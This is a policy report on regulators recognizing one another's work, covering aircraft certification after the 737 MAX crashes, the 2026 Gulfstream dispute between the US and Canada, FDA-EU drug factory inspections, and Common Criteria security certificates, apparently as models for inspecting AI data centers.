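The agreement now requires communications to be in English. The FAA and EASA's guidance reached its tenth change in June 2025, according to *FAA/EASA MAG Change 10 Released* (2025), an update from ARSA, the repair stations' trade association. ARSA's *Maintenance Annex Guidance Change 3* (2013) describes an earlier revision that required the two authorities to coordinate outside audits, such as the inspector general's. American auditors need foreign cooperation to examine an inspection system in Europe, even though they are checking how well their own government protects American passengers.

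### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both accidents, a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. MCAS was meant to help the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high.

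Boeing had certified the MAX as a change to the 737, a design from the 1960s, rather than as a new aircraft. During development, Boeing increased how far a single MCAS activation could move the horizontal stabilizer, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA delegated much of the certification work to a unit of Boeing employees who could make official findings on the agency's behalf.

After the crashes, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reviewed the certification. In October 2019 they concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved to assess Boeing's work on it independently. They thought delegation could be safe if the authority supervised it properly. The US House transportation committee later published notes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees considered describing MCAS as part of an existing system. They expected that calling it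 a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training.

EASA approved the MAX in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. Validators concentrate on what is new, so they are less likely to look closely at a feature that seems like a minor extension of an old system. The agreement also required EASA to treat findings by Boeing's authorized staff as if the FAA had made them. EASA's certificate therefore rested largely on the FAA's work, which rested partly on Boeing's. An airline that saw approvals from two respected regulators might have assumed that two separate teams had examined MCAS closely.

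Canada had relied on the FAA too. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canadian authorities had essentially rubber-stamped the MAX.

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and the aircraft kept flying. China's regulator was the first to ground it, on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash. That same day, the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the MAX airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA stopped flights on March 12, and Canada and the United States followed on March 13. The agreement allowed EASA to act immediately where safety was at stake, without waiting for consultations.

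The FAA, the home authority, was among the last to ground the aircraft. It may have wanted firmer evidence of a link between the crashes, which is defensible for the authority with the most technical data. But it had also approved the design, and a grounding would call that approval into question. Foreign regulators had less to defend, and their freedom to override the FAA probably protected passengers more in those three days than their earlier validation of the design had.

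The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on November 18, 2020. EASA waited until January 27, 2021, because it had set its own conditions. It insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself instead of delegating to the FAA, and on reviewing the flight controls more widely. It also wanted the two accidents to be sufficiently understood and crews to be adequately trained. EASA's own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020.

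The FAA and EASA required most of the same changes to the MAX, including new pilot training and revised software that compares both sensors. Unlike the FAA, EASA allowed crews to silence a false stall warning, which shakes the control column, by pulling a circuit breaker. It also temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landing approaches. Canada also adopted a procedure for stopping the false warning. These differences were small, but EASA could settle them only because it had kept enough engineers and test pilots to do the work. A regulator that had relied on the FAA for years and lost its own expertise would have had to ground the aircraft indefinitely or rely on the FAA's judgment again.

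Afterwards, European regulators examined American designs more closely. They delayed their endorsement of some US decisions and pressed for further design changes, which caused tension with the FAA, according to *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals* (Shepardson and Lampert, 2026). Canada also became more cautious. Gradek said its officials now wanted to go through applications "like a fine-tooth comb". The FAA looked more closely at how far manufacturers could certify their own aircraft, according to Ross Aimer, an aviation consultant quoted by The Canadian Press.

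The text of the US–EU agreement changed much less. On March 7, 2019, three days before the Ethiopian crash, the oversight board confirmed that both authorities had reduced their involvement in one type of Basic design change. On November 19, 2020, the day after the FAA cleared the MAX, the board extended this reduced involvement to all Basic changes. The 25 percent limit for Non-Basic products remains in the 2025 EASA text. European regulators seem to have become stricter mainly by using the discretion they already had and applying more of it to complex designs.

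### The US–Canada dispute over Gulfstream jets

Canada and the United States signed their current aviation safety agreement on June 12, 2000. It covers designs and repair workshops, among other things, according to Transport Canada's *Maintenance Implementation Procedures*. As with Europe, each country accepts some of its partner's products automatically and validates others. The FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain Canadian Design Approvals* (2025) lists three routes into Canada, and the easiest requires neither an application nor a Canadian approval.

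Four Gulfstream business jets did not qualify for the easiest route to Canadian approval. The FAA certified the G500 in 2018, the G600 in 2019, the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in 2025, but Canada had approved none of them at the start of 2026. The applications for the G500 and G600 had been pending for about six years, according to Business Jet Traveler, and Gulfstream had applied for the other two in 2024.

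Gradek attributed the delay mainly to a concern at Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, that the fuel systems might freeze in very cold conditions. The FAA had granted an exemption that let Gulfstream certify the jets before resolving the icing question. WTOP's *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026) reports that the company had until the end of 2026 to prove that the G700 and G800 worked properly where ice might form in the fuel system. Canada had a plausible reason to hesitate, since it is colder than most of the United States and the FAA considered the question open. However, EASA had approved the G800 in April 2025. Gradek also blamed staff losses and the tighter rules that followed the MAX crashes, which would explain some of the delay even if Transport Canada had no special doubts about Gulfstream.

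On January 29, 2026, President Trump announced that the United States was decertifying Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada certified the Gulfstreams. Montreal-based Bombardier is Gulfstream's direct rival. Trump also threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft. The two countries were already in a wider trade dispute. A few days earlier, he had threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods over a trade deal with China, according to *Trump expands trade war with Canada, threatening 50% aircraft tariff* (Price and Gillies, 2026).

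The threat covered 5,425 Canadian-built aircraft in service and registered in the United States, including 150 Global Expresses, according to the data company Cirium. American Airlines and Delta used Canadian-built aircraft on many regional routes. Airline officials told Shepardson and Lampert that letting the United States decertify aircraft for economic reasons would give other countries a powerful weapon and could put the whole system at risk.

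Trump's legal power to decertify Canadian aircraft was doubtful, because certification belongs to the FAA, which under existing regulations appears able to revoke a certificate only for safety reasons. McGill University's *Trump’s threats of Canadian aircraft decertification unlikely to happen* (2026) reports that the president's staff quickly backed away from the threat. But the FAA also joined the dispute. According to Bloomberg's *FAA Backs Trump’s Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026), its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said he expected other authorities to accept American certifications and questioned whether they devoted as many resources to US products as the FAA did to theirs.

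That complaint about resources was legitimate, because a partner can obstruct imports by processing applications slowly without rejecting any. The US–EU agreement guards against this with time limits for Basic approvals. The expectation of automatic acceptance was less justified, because global aviation rules let a country refuse a foreign design or ask for more data, and few regulators would want to give up that right after the 737 MAX crashes.

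Air Data News' *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 days after approving smaller models* reports that Canada approved the G500 and G600 on February 15 and the G700 and G800 on February 23. The last approval came 25 days after the threat. Transport Minister Steven MacKinnon denied that political pressure had influenced the decisions, and had said earlier in the month that he did not interfere in certification. But Gradek said that Transport Canada's position changed after Trump's announcement.

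The timing supports Gradek, at least on the speed of the decisions. Applications that had waited six years went through in under a month, while Gulfstream still had until December to satisfy the FAA about icing on the larger jets. This does not show that Canada approved an unsafe aircraft, since its engineers may have been close to finishing or may have received data that settled their doubts. But outsiders can no longer easily tell whether the Canadian approvals reflect an independent technical judgment, which is the reason for having a second regulator.

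The approvals did not protect Canada for long. After trade talks collapsed in August 2026, Trump again accused the country of having blocked Gulfstream, although all four jets had been certified for six months. On September 7 he called for an end to Bombardier sales in the United States. Later that month his administration banned imports of many Canadian alcoholic drinks, motorcycles and dairy products, but took no action against Bombardier.

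Shepardson and Lampert (2026) report in *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing US jobs* that Trump had dropped the threat by October 20. The United States never decertified the Canadian fleet, so the recognition of existing certificates survived both rounds of the dispute. Trump said he had learned that Bombardier had a presence in Kansas, and he did not mention the aviation agreement in explaining his decision. The company employs 1,500 people in Wichita, and a Republican senator from Kansas who had lobbied for it faced a difficult re-election.

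## Mutual recognition of medicine factory inspections

The United States and the European Union accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, as they do with aircraft repair stations, but it took them two attempts to set this up. In 1998 they signed an agreement whose annex on medicines never came fully into operation. They rewrote the annex in 2017, and by July 2019 the United States had recognized the inspectorate of every EU member state. Both attempts covered the same kind of factory and many of the same inspectorates, so comparing them gives some idea of what recognition depends on.

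### What an inspector looks for in a factory

Good manufacturing practice is the set of systems a company uses to give every batch of a medicine the right identity, strength, quality and purity. They cover raw materials, written procedures, equipment, laboratory tests and the investigation of anything that goes wrong. Regulators inspect these systems because testing the finished product is not enough. Laboratory tests usually destroy the tablets, so a company can test only a sample of each batch.

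*Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, describes the American inspections. On a routine visit, investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine six areas: materials, quality control, production, facilities and equipment, packaging and labeling, and laboratory controls. The FDA also inspects some factories before it approves a new drug, and others when it suspects a specific problem. In December 2022 it began investigating infections from contaminated eye drops. Some patients lost their sight and others died. FDA inspectors found that the factory had failed to follow procedures for preventing microbial contamination.

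Inspectors find much of their evidence in a factory's records. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, which covers the fiscal year ending in September 2025, lists failure to investigate discrepancies and failed batches among the top findings that lead the agency to withhold approval over problems at a factory. A security inspector at a data center has to judge controls in a similar way.

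All ten current and former investigators whom GAO interviewed preferred visiting a site to checking it remotely, except in limited circumstances. During the Covid-19 pandemic the FDA tried video tours of foreign factories, but it conducted only nine in three years. Wi-Fi signals failed behind thick walls, and the company controlled the camera, so investigators could not be sure they were getting a complete view.

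The FDA cannot visit every factory each year. In January 2024 it listed 4,743 establishments as subject to inspection, 58 percent of them abroad, but it had conducted 1,065 inspections in the previous fiscal year. When it can safely leave a European factory to European inspectors, it can send its own team somewhere else.

### The 1998 agreement

Under the 1998 medicines annex, each side would normally endorse the other's inspection reports once it had found the other's regulatory system equivalent to its own. The US version of the annex describes that finding as the "cornerstone" of the arrangement (Code of Federal Regulations, 1998). The two sides agreed to a three-year transition (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016).

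In its final rule (Federal Register, 1998), the FDA predicted that mutual recognition would reduce the need for expensive foreign inspections. It also thought that joint work during the transition could bring American and European requirements closer together, so it expected common practice to result from the recognition process.

The FDA's preparations did not match these hopes. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) found that nearly three months into the transition, the agency had no comprehensive plan for the equivalence assessments and could not provide an updated cost estimate. The assessments would take considerable work because the FDA would have to examine the inspection system of each EU member state, as the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out in a letter to the agency.

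The transition period passed without the annex coming fully into operation. PharmTech, a trade magazine, attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets and doubts about whether every member state's inspectors were competent. The EU also admitted ten members in 2004, giving the FDA ten more countries to assess. The FDA has since revoked the old regulations in a final rule because the 2017 annex partly superseded them, according to its *Revocation of Regulations Regarding the Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice*.

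### What changed by 2017

The most visible change in the new text, USTR's *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*, was in the wording. The EU still assesses whether the FDA is "equivalent", but the FDA now assesses whether each European authority is "capable". This probably mattered less than it seems, because the 1998 annex required only that the two systems be "sufficiently comparable" for inspections to yield adequate information, and the 2017 definition of equivalence repeats the phrase. But the new annex adds that neither term requires identical procedures, which may have discouraged officials from treating every difference as an obstacle.

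In 2012, Congress authorized the FDA to recognize inspections by any foreign authority that the agency found capable of meeting US requirements. A recognized report therefore counts toward the inspections the law requires the FDA to conduct. Without this change in the law, the FDA would have had to send its own team even if it fully trusted a European report.

According to PharmTech, the two sides had also tried joint inspections, shared inspection work and met regularly over the seven years before the new annex. The FDA had begun to observe the audits that European inspectorates carry out on one another under the EU's Joint Audit Programme. RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the FDA first watched British and Norwegian auditors examine Sweden's inspectorate and then observed 13 more audits. Observing audits that the Europeans were already doing saved the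 FDA a great deal of effort, because it had to assess 28 national authorities, while the EU had to assess only one American agency.

An inspection report can describe how a company makes its product in enough detail to help a competitor. The FDA used to remove such trade secrets before sending reports to Europe. In August 2017 the FDA, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the national authorities, signed a separate confidentiality commitment that let the FDA share complete reports.

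They could have tried to avoid the problem by exchanging certificates instead. Many regulators issue a certificate after a successful inspection, usually valid for three years, and some accept a trusted partner's certificate in place of a visit. The FDA does neither. Its officials told GAO that they once received a foreign report that was only three pages long and had too little detail to be useful. The FDA would recognize foreign inspections only if it could see the evidence, so European companies had to accept that the U.S. government would hold detailed accounts of their factories.

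The negotiators also set deadlines. The main provisions would not take effect until the FDA had assessed at least eight authorities, which it had to do by November 1, 2017. If it had not assessed all 28 by July 15, 2019, the annex would end, provided that the Europeans had submitted their documents on time. The EU would not waive its import tests on American medicines until the FDA had recognized every member state, so American exporters also had a reason to want the assessments finished.

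The FDA met every deadline in the annex. It recognized eight authorities by November 2017, four more by March 2018, two by June and six by December. BioPharm International reports that the first eight included Britain's. The last eight followed in 2019. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) dates the final recognition, of Slovakia, to July 11, four days before the annex would have expired.

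A deadline like this can tempt an agency to approve an inspectorate it still doubts. The annex reduced the temptation somewhat, because a rejection also counted as a completed assessment. However, if the two sides could not settle a disagreement over an assessment, the EU could end the whole annex by formal notice. The FDA therefore had reason to be careful about failing an inspectorate, and it did not permanently fail any.

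### How Portugal's inspectorate qualified

The FDA recognized Portugal's medicines authority, Infarmed, on September 14, 2018. The annex prescribed the same procedure for every member state, but the FDA could waive some of the documents.

The process began with an audit of the authority by inspectors from other European countries. The FDA had to receive three months' notice so that it could send an observer. The auditors used a list of 78 indicators and accompanied the authority's inspectors on a factory inspection, so they could compare its written procedures with what its staff did in practice.

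The EU then sent the final audit report to the FDA, at least 60 days before Infarmed's own documents were due. The FDA had 20 days to give Infarmed a checklist of what to submit, and Infarmed had 40 days to assemble it. The package had to contain:

- the audit report, with the full report of the factory inspection that the auditors had watched, and evidence of how the authority was correcting any faults
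- three further inspection reports
- training records for every inspector who had worked on those inspections, and the procedures for training and qualifying inspectors
- an account of how the authority finalizes its reports
- a questionnaire on conflicts of interest, signed by one of the authority's leaders
- a list of the factories under its supervision.

The FDA had the documents translated into English and then had 70 days to decide. It could ask for more information in the meantime. It had committed two teams to the work, so it could assess two countries at a time.

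The FDA judged each authority on seven criteria. The authority needed the legal power to inspect against a standard of good manufacturing practice, a sound way of managing conflicts of interest, the ability to evaluate and reduce risks, proper oversight of its factories, enough resources, and qualified inspectors. It also needed the means to protect the public from bad medicines, so an authority with excellent inspectors could fail if it could not act on their findings.

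If the FDA rejected an authority, it had to explain why in enough detail for the authority to correct the problem. A joint committee would then try to agree within three months on the steps to a reassessment limited to the reasons for the rejection.

Four inspection reports are a small sample of any inspectorate's work, and the annex did not require the FDA to reinspect Portuguese factories to see whether it reached the same results. The assessment could show that Infarmed had a sound system and could apply it well while auditors were watching, but it offered less assurance about Infarmed's routine inspections.

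Later checks are lighter than the yearly sampling in aviation. Each recognized authority must be audited every five to six years, and the FDA may observe the audit. If six years pass without one, the FDA can do its own. European auditors carried out nine on-site audits in 2025, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026), and an FDA representative attended all of the group's meetings that year. The yearly audits and meetings keep the FDA regularly informed about the European system as a whole, even if it sees each inspectorate only occasionally.

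### Accepting the facts but not the verdict

The annex obliges each side to accept the other's inspection documents, but it defines acceptance only as relying on "the factual findings" in them. If Infarmed, the Portuguese regulator, reports that a factory skipped a sterility test, the FDA takes that as fact and decides for itself what follows under US law. This arrangement falls between reliance and full mutual recognition, because the FDA normally has to use the Portuguese evidence but keeps the final judgment about the factory.

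The distinction between sharing an inspection report and sharing only a certificate matters because national rules still differ. The United States requires companies to make penicillin in separate facilities to keep traces of it out of other drugs, but some other countries do not. An inspector from one of those countries might find nothing wrong with a shared building. The FDA could still spot the problem from a report that described the layout, but not from a certificate alone.

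A recognized authority must send a report within 30 days of a request. If the report is not enough, the importing side can ask for a new inspection and specify what inspectors should examine. The authority has 15 days to say whether it can do the work in time. FDA officials told GAO that some of these requests are not fulfilled by the time the FDA needs the results, so the agency has to send its own team. Recognition gives an accepting state no control over how its partner assigns inspectors.

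Either side may reject a particular document, for example if the report is inconsistent or the factory's products have turned out to be defective, but it has to give its reasons. Each side may also still inspect factories in the other's territory, although the annex describes this as an exception to normal practice. The FDA might do so after a tip from a confidential informant, or when it expects the case to end in court. The inspecting side must notify the local authority in writing beforehand, and the local authority may join the visit. At a data center, this notice could defeat the purpose of the inspection if the visiting inspectors suspected the host government itself.

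A government can suspend its recognition of one national authority without affecting the others. It must give its reasons in writing and discuss them if asked, but USTR's text sets no notice period. After a suspension, it no longer has to accept new documents from that authority, but it continues to accept older ones unless it sees a danger to health. Suspension is slower under the US–EU aviation agreement, which normally requires a correction plan first.

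### Products and countries added later

The negotiators began with the easier products. The annex excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, as well as immunological medicines for animals. It left other veterinary medicines, human vaccines and medicines derived from plasma to be decided later.

Mutual recognition was extended to veterinary medicines in May 2023, when the FDA recognized 16 national authorities. The FDA finished assessing the rest on May 29, 2026, so the second round took three years even though the agency already knew the countries well. In some countries, the same agency handles both human and animal medicines.

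Vaccines and plasma products are still outside the arrangement. The annex called for a decision by July 2022 on whether to include them. European inspectors were still working on it in 2025, and EMA listed it as a future step in June 2026. In the meantime, each side must notify the local authority before a routine inspection of a factory that makes these products and let that authority take part. These joint visits are supposed to build the experience needed to decide.

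Mutual recognition only partly covers inspections done before a new drug is approved. The two sides can ask each other to carry out these inspections, but work on including them more fully was "put on-hold", according to the European inspectors' 2021 annual report, quoted in *Despite MRA*, an article for drug manufacturers. The FDA can still consult earlier European inspections of a factory when a company applies to make a new drug there. It did so 69 times in the 2025 fiscal year, more than in any previous year.

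The annex also allows, but does not require, each side to accept the other's inspections of factories in third countries, such as a plant in India that supplies both markets. The FDA began accepting these inspections in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped most travel, and used about 30 of the resulting reports in the 2021 fiscal year. By 2023 the number had fallen below five, because European regulators were inspecting less abroad.

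The EU took the corresponding step on October 1, 2025, after a pilot program. Its national authorities may now postpone inspecting a factory outside the United States if the FDA has already inspected it. They decide case by case, and GaBI Online's *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* (2026) stresses that this is voluntary.

Third-country inspections are harder to share because factories in China and India are more likely than those in Europe to make American and European products on separate lines or in separate buildings. The inspected companies pay for European inspections, and their fees may not cover inspecting a separate building where American products are made. A European team can therefore inspect an Indian site thoroughly and still produce a report that is useless to the FDA.

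### Inspections saved and moved

According to GAO, the FDA relied on inspections that European authorities made in their own countries, instead of doing its own, about 100 times in fiscal year 2019, more than 160 times in 2020 and almost 200 times in 2023. The number dipped between 2020 and 2023, when the pandemic reduced inspections everywhere. GMP Publishing's summary of the FDA's figures gives a record 198 partner inspections for 2024.

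The FDA's figures for 2025 conflict. Its quality report counts 61 partner inspections, while its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* to Congress counts 392 routine ones and one prompted by a specific concern. The report to Congress also covers animal drugs and more kinds of biological products, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole difference, and neither document explains it. The use of partner inspections fell by more than two-thirds in 2025 if the lower figure is comparable with earlier years, and roughly doubled if the higher one is.

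GAO's figures by country can also be used to look for an effect. The FDA recognized Germany's inspectorate in June 2019, near the end of that fiscal year, so most of the German inspections in the 2019 column below took place before recognition.

| Country | FDA inspections, 2019 | FDA inspections, 2023 | Change | Recognition by the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 20 | −71% | June 2019 |
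| Canada | 70 | 33 | −53% | None |
| China | 167 | 90 | −46% | None |
| Japan | 51 | 32 | −37% | None |
| India | 305 | 212 | −30% | None |
| Switzerland | 29 | 37 | +28% | 2023 |

Inspections in Germany fell the most, as one would expect if recognition was working. They rose in Switzerland, whose agreement with the United States took effect only in 2023. But inspections in Canada halved without any agreement, because the FDA was short of staff and still recovering from the pandemic. Recognition probably explains some, but not all, of the German decline.

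By the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA's inspection effort had moved away from Europe. The quality report lists 103 inspections there, including those by partners, compared with 163 in China and 207 in India. If all 61 partner inspections took place in Europe, the FDA's own staff carried out only 42 there.

The negotiators wanted this shift, but it has had a drawback for investigators. FDA officials told GAO that as trips to Europe have become rarer, a larger share of foreign travel is to India and China, with longer journeys and harder conditions. They described travel as the biggest cause of resignations among investigators. Turnover in the main group of investigators was 22 percent in both 2022 and 2023, and by May 2024 about 63 percent of investigators had less than five years' experience. Recognition removed some of the more comfortable assignments from an already unpopular job, though it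 did not cause the staff shortage.

Companies have also saved work. Since July 11, 2019, importers into the EU have not had to repeat laboratory tests on each batch of an American medicine if the manufacturer has done them in the United States. The same has applied to veterinary medicines since May 29, 2026.

Mutual recognition saves the FDA the least in the countries where it has the most to inspect. China and India have nearly 40 percent of the foreign establishments that make drugs for the American market, but the FDA has not sought an agreement with either because, its officials said, the two countries' regulators have limited capacity and immature systems. A state can most easily give up its own inspections in countries it was already least worried about.

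### Whether common practice has to come first

Inspectors in many countries had begun to work in similar ways long before the 2017 annex, largely through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S). This consortium of 56 regulators develops common inspection standards, trains inspectors together and assesses its members' inspectorates, but it does not require members to accept each other's inspection results. The EU's list of 78 audit indicators derives largely from its assessment method.

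The scheme grew out of a 1970 treaty in which members of the European Free Trade Association promised to recognize each other's factory inspections. EU law later prevented new countries from joining the treaty, so in 1995 the regulators set up the scheme as an informal arrangement among themselves, under which they cooperate but are not obliged to recognize each other's inspections.

The pandemic showed how much difference the obligation makes. In March 2020 the FDA began to use more inspection reports from PIC/S members outside Europe. It combined them with other information to make decisions, but it could not count them as inspections. RAPS reported that only the FDA's own visits and the reports of recognized European regulators satisfied its legal duty to inspect factories according to risk. A site that another PIC/S member had inspected would still need an FDA visit soon. Officials also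 found these reports laborious to use because they had to assess each one separately.

Shared training and methods are therefore not enough to reduce the number of inspections. It is less clear whether they are necessary. The two annexes fit the claim that common practice must come first, since the 1998 attempt failed and the 2017 one succeeded after years of joint work. The FDA could also borrow an audit system whose indicators regulators on several continents already knew. Assessing 28 inspectorates in under two and a half years would have been much harder if each had used its own method.

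But many other things changed between the two attempts. In 1998 the FDA lacked a proper plan, an updated budget, the authority that Congress gave it in 2012 and a full solution for trade secrets. Any of these gaps could have delayed the annex even if European and American inspectors had shared the same training. With only one failure and one success to compare, nobody can separate the effect of common practice from the effects of the other changes.

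The United States and Europe also began recognizing each other's inspections before their practices were uniform. The FDA accepted eight authorities while it was still assessing the other 20, and American and European rules still differ. Joint training has continued. In October 2025, for example, European inspectors held a two-day course in Vienna on writing inspection reports, which is useful because a foreign regulator may have to rely on them. The FDA predicted in 1998 that the work of recognition would itself bring practices closer together, and this was a fairly reasonable prediction.

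The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that governments need a common way to examine each other's inspectorates before recognizing them. The inspectorates can use different procedures as long as an outsider can tell whether each one works. Governments that lack such a method could develop it during a transition, but they would need the staff and deadlines that the FDA lacked in 1998.

How far regulators rely on each other also depends on their resources. GAO interviewed seven foreign regulators, all of which use others' inspection results. The regulators of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain do so in most decisions about foreign factories, and cited limited staff and resources as reasons. Japan's regulator never bases a decision on shared results alone. The FDA considered agreements with Norway and Iceland, whose regulatory systems it regards as more mature than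 those of China and India. It decided against the agreements because Norway and Iceland have too few factories supplying the American market to justify the work.

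## Common Criteria certificates for security products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and 36 countries recognize certificates based on it. Governments use these certificates when they buy firewalls, smart cards, encrypted drives and similar equipment. A Common Criteria evaluator has to anticipate an intelligent attacker, as a data-center security inspector would, whereas aviation and medicines inspectors look mainly for faults and poor practice. For some products, evaluators also inspect the buildings where companies design and make them.

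### From a security target to a certificate

Suppose a French company makes a hardware security module, a sealed box that creates and stores encryption keys. A data center such as the one at Sines might use it to hold the keys that decrypt stored model weights.

The company first writes a security target, a document that describes what the product protects, which threats it faces and which functions counter them. One function might erase the keys if someone opens the casing. The target also lists assumptions, for example that the module is in a locked room. Evaluators test the product only against this document, so a company that writes a narrow target can get a certificate for a product with serious weaknesses that the target doesn't cover.

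A protection profile limits this freedom. It is a standard set of security requirements for a category of products, and a company that claims to conform to it has to meet all of them. Buyers can then compare rival products. The European standard EN 419221-5 is the profile for modules like this one.

The company also chooses how closely the evaluators will look. Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs.

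| Level | Official description | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic, using publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | High |
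| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) means that evaluators examined more evidence, not that the product has more security functions. Companies can add single requirements from a higher level, which certificates mark with a plus sign. Makers of security modules, for example, often combine EAL4 with resistance to the strongest class of attacker. To grade an attack, evaluators score the time, expertise, equipment, access and inside knowledge it would take.

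The company then hires a licensed laboratory, usually a private firm, and gives it design documents and, where necessary, source code. The laboratory's staff test the security functions, try to break into the module and write a technical report. The national certification body, which in France is the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, checks that the findings follow from the evidence and issues the certificate. Because the company pays the laboratory, the certification body's review is an important safeguard against lenient testing.

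ANSSI publishes the certificate with a report on the exact version tested, its configuration and the assumptions behind the result. The laboratory's full technical report stays confidential, so a foreign government normally decides from a summary. The FDA would not accept only a summary from a medicines inspectorate. A summary is easier to accept for a security product, because a government with doubts can buy the module and test it in its own laboratory, which it could not do with a data center.

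### The worldwide arrangement

The participating governments recognize these certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 countries that both issue and accept certificates, including the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Turkey and Qatar. Another 18, including Britain, Israel, Ukraine, Pakistan and Ethiopia, only accept them. Portugal is not a member, but EU law now binds it to a European version of the system.

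Before a country can issue recognized certificates, experts from existing issuers watch its certification body handle real evaluations. Poland joined as an accepting member in December 2018 and qualified as an issuer in February 2023, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. After a certification body qualifies, experts from other members reassess it at least every five years.

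Accepting members need no laboratories or certification staff, which makes membership cheap. The arrangement grew from 28 countries in June 2017 to 36 in August 2025, mostly by adding accepting members. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its cybersecurity agency considered product evaluation less and less relevant to security as a whole and saw little demand from British developers. New Zealand stopped in 2021. Both still accept certificates, and Britain promised to keep helping to write standards. That work may preserve some expertise, but a country that no longer evaluates products will find it harder to tell when a partner's evaluation is poor.

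Under the arrangement, members "should" recognize one another's certificates, but unlike countries bound by aviation treaties, they have no legal obligation to do so. They can also refuse a certificate when the product would protect classified information, though CCRA rules limit the refusal to "that application only". Germany could therefore accept a Turkish certificate for a firewall in a tax office and reject it for the same firewall on a military network. If governments copied this exception for AI data centers, they would exempt any site that does classified work, which might include some of the most important ones.

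The members' certification bodies also illustrate the conflict of interest that a host inspectorate would face. Spain's belongs to its national intelligence service. The American one is part of the Defense Department and has its address at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency is headquartered. Such bodies can draw on excellent technical knowledge, but when they find a weakness, colleagues in the same government might want to exploit it.

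### Why the 2014 revision lowered the recognized level

Under the original arrangement of May 2000, members recognized certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2. They still recognize requirements up to EAL4 if the product conforms to a collaborative protection profile written by an international group of governments, manufacturers and laboratories (the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*).

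The change was a response to inconsistent evaluations. Manufacturers wrote their own security targets, and evaluators had wide discretion over how to test them, so two EAL4 certificates could reflect very different work. With a joint profile, experts agree on the requirements and tests in advance. The arrangement's management committee expected this to produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results" (CCRA vision statement, 2012). All members supported the idea of joint profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit for other products.

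If a certificate goes beyond the limit, members recognize the evaluation only up to that limit, as BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. The French module's profile is a European standard and not one of the arrangement's joint profiles, so Britain and the United States would treat the module's EAL4+ certificate as EAL2. An American agency that wanted more assurance would have to obtain it some other way.

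The evaluation laboratory atsec (2012) objected that governments often need specialized products for which nobody is likely to write a joint profile. Governments could no longer share the cost of evaluating these products above EAL2. atsec quoted Yi Mao, who observed that a manufacturer might lack a suitable profile simply because its product was new. The objection was reasonable, although atsec had a commercial interest in the higher limit because laboratories earn more from deeper evaluations.

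A year later, atsec (2013) counted 119 protection profiles on the arrangement's website and found no joint ones. It thought the members had misdiagnosed the problem. In its view, they had never specified how competent certification bodies and laboratories had to be, or set up oversight thorough enough to make their results comparable.

Joint profiles followed for products including network devices, drive encryption and printers, but they took a long time. The group working on dedicated security components, hardware that protects keys and similar secrets, released a draft on threats in December 2016 and finished its profile in September 2020. The database group took about as long. The application software group published a draft description of the security problem in April 2017 and was still consulting on drafts in June 2021. If a profile for AI data centers took four years to write, operators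 would already have begun replacing the hardware it described.

The lower limit probably also helped the arrangement grow, because a government that has doubts about a distant member's evaluators risks less by accepting their work at EAL2 than at EAL4.

### Higher recognition in Europe

A smaller group of European governments went further with an agreement called SOG-IS, named after the committee of senior officials that runs it. The current version dates from 2010 and replaced one from 1999. BSI notes that members recognize certificates up to EAL4 without requiring a joint profile, and certificates above EAL4 only in certain technical domains.

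One domain covers smart cards and similar devices, and the other covers hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals and security modules. Members decide which certification bodies qualify for each. When the agreement took effect, the bodies of Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Spain qualified for general recognition, but Spain's did not yet qualify for smart cards. France now qualifies in both domains up to EAL7, according to ANSSI's *International Agreements*. The agreement lets a government trust a partner's work on one kind of product without trusting all of that partner's work.

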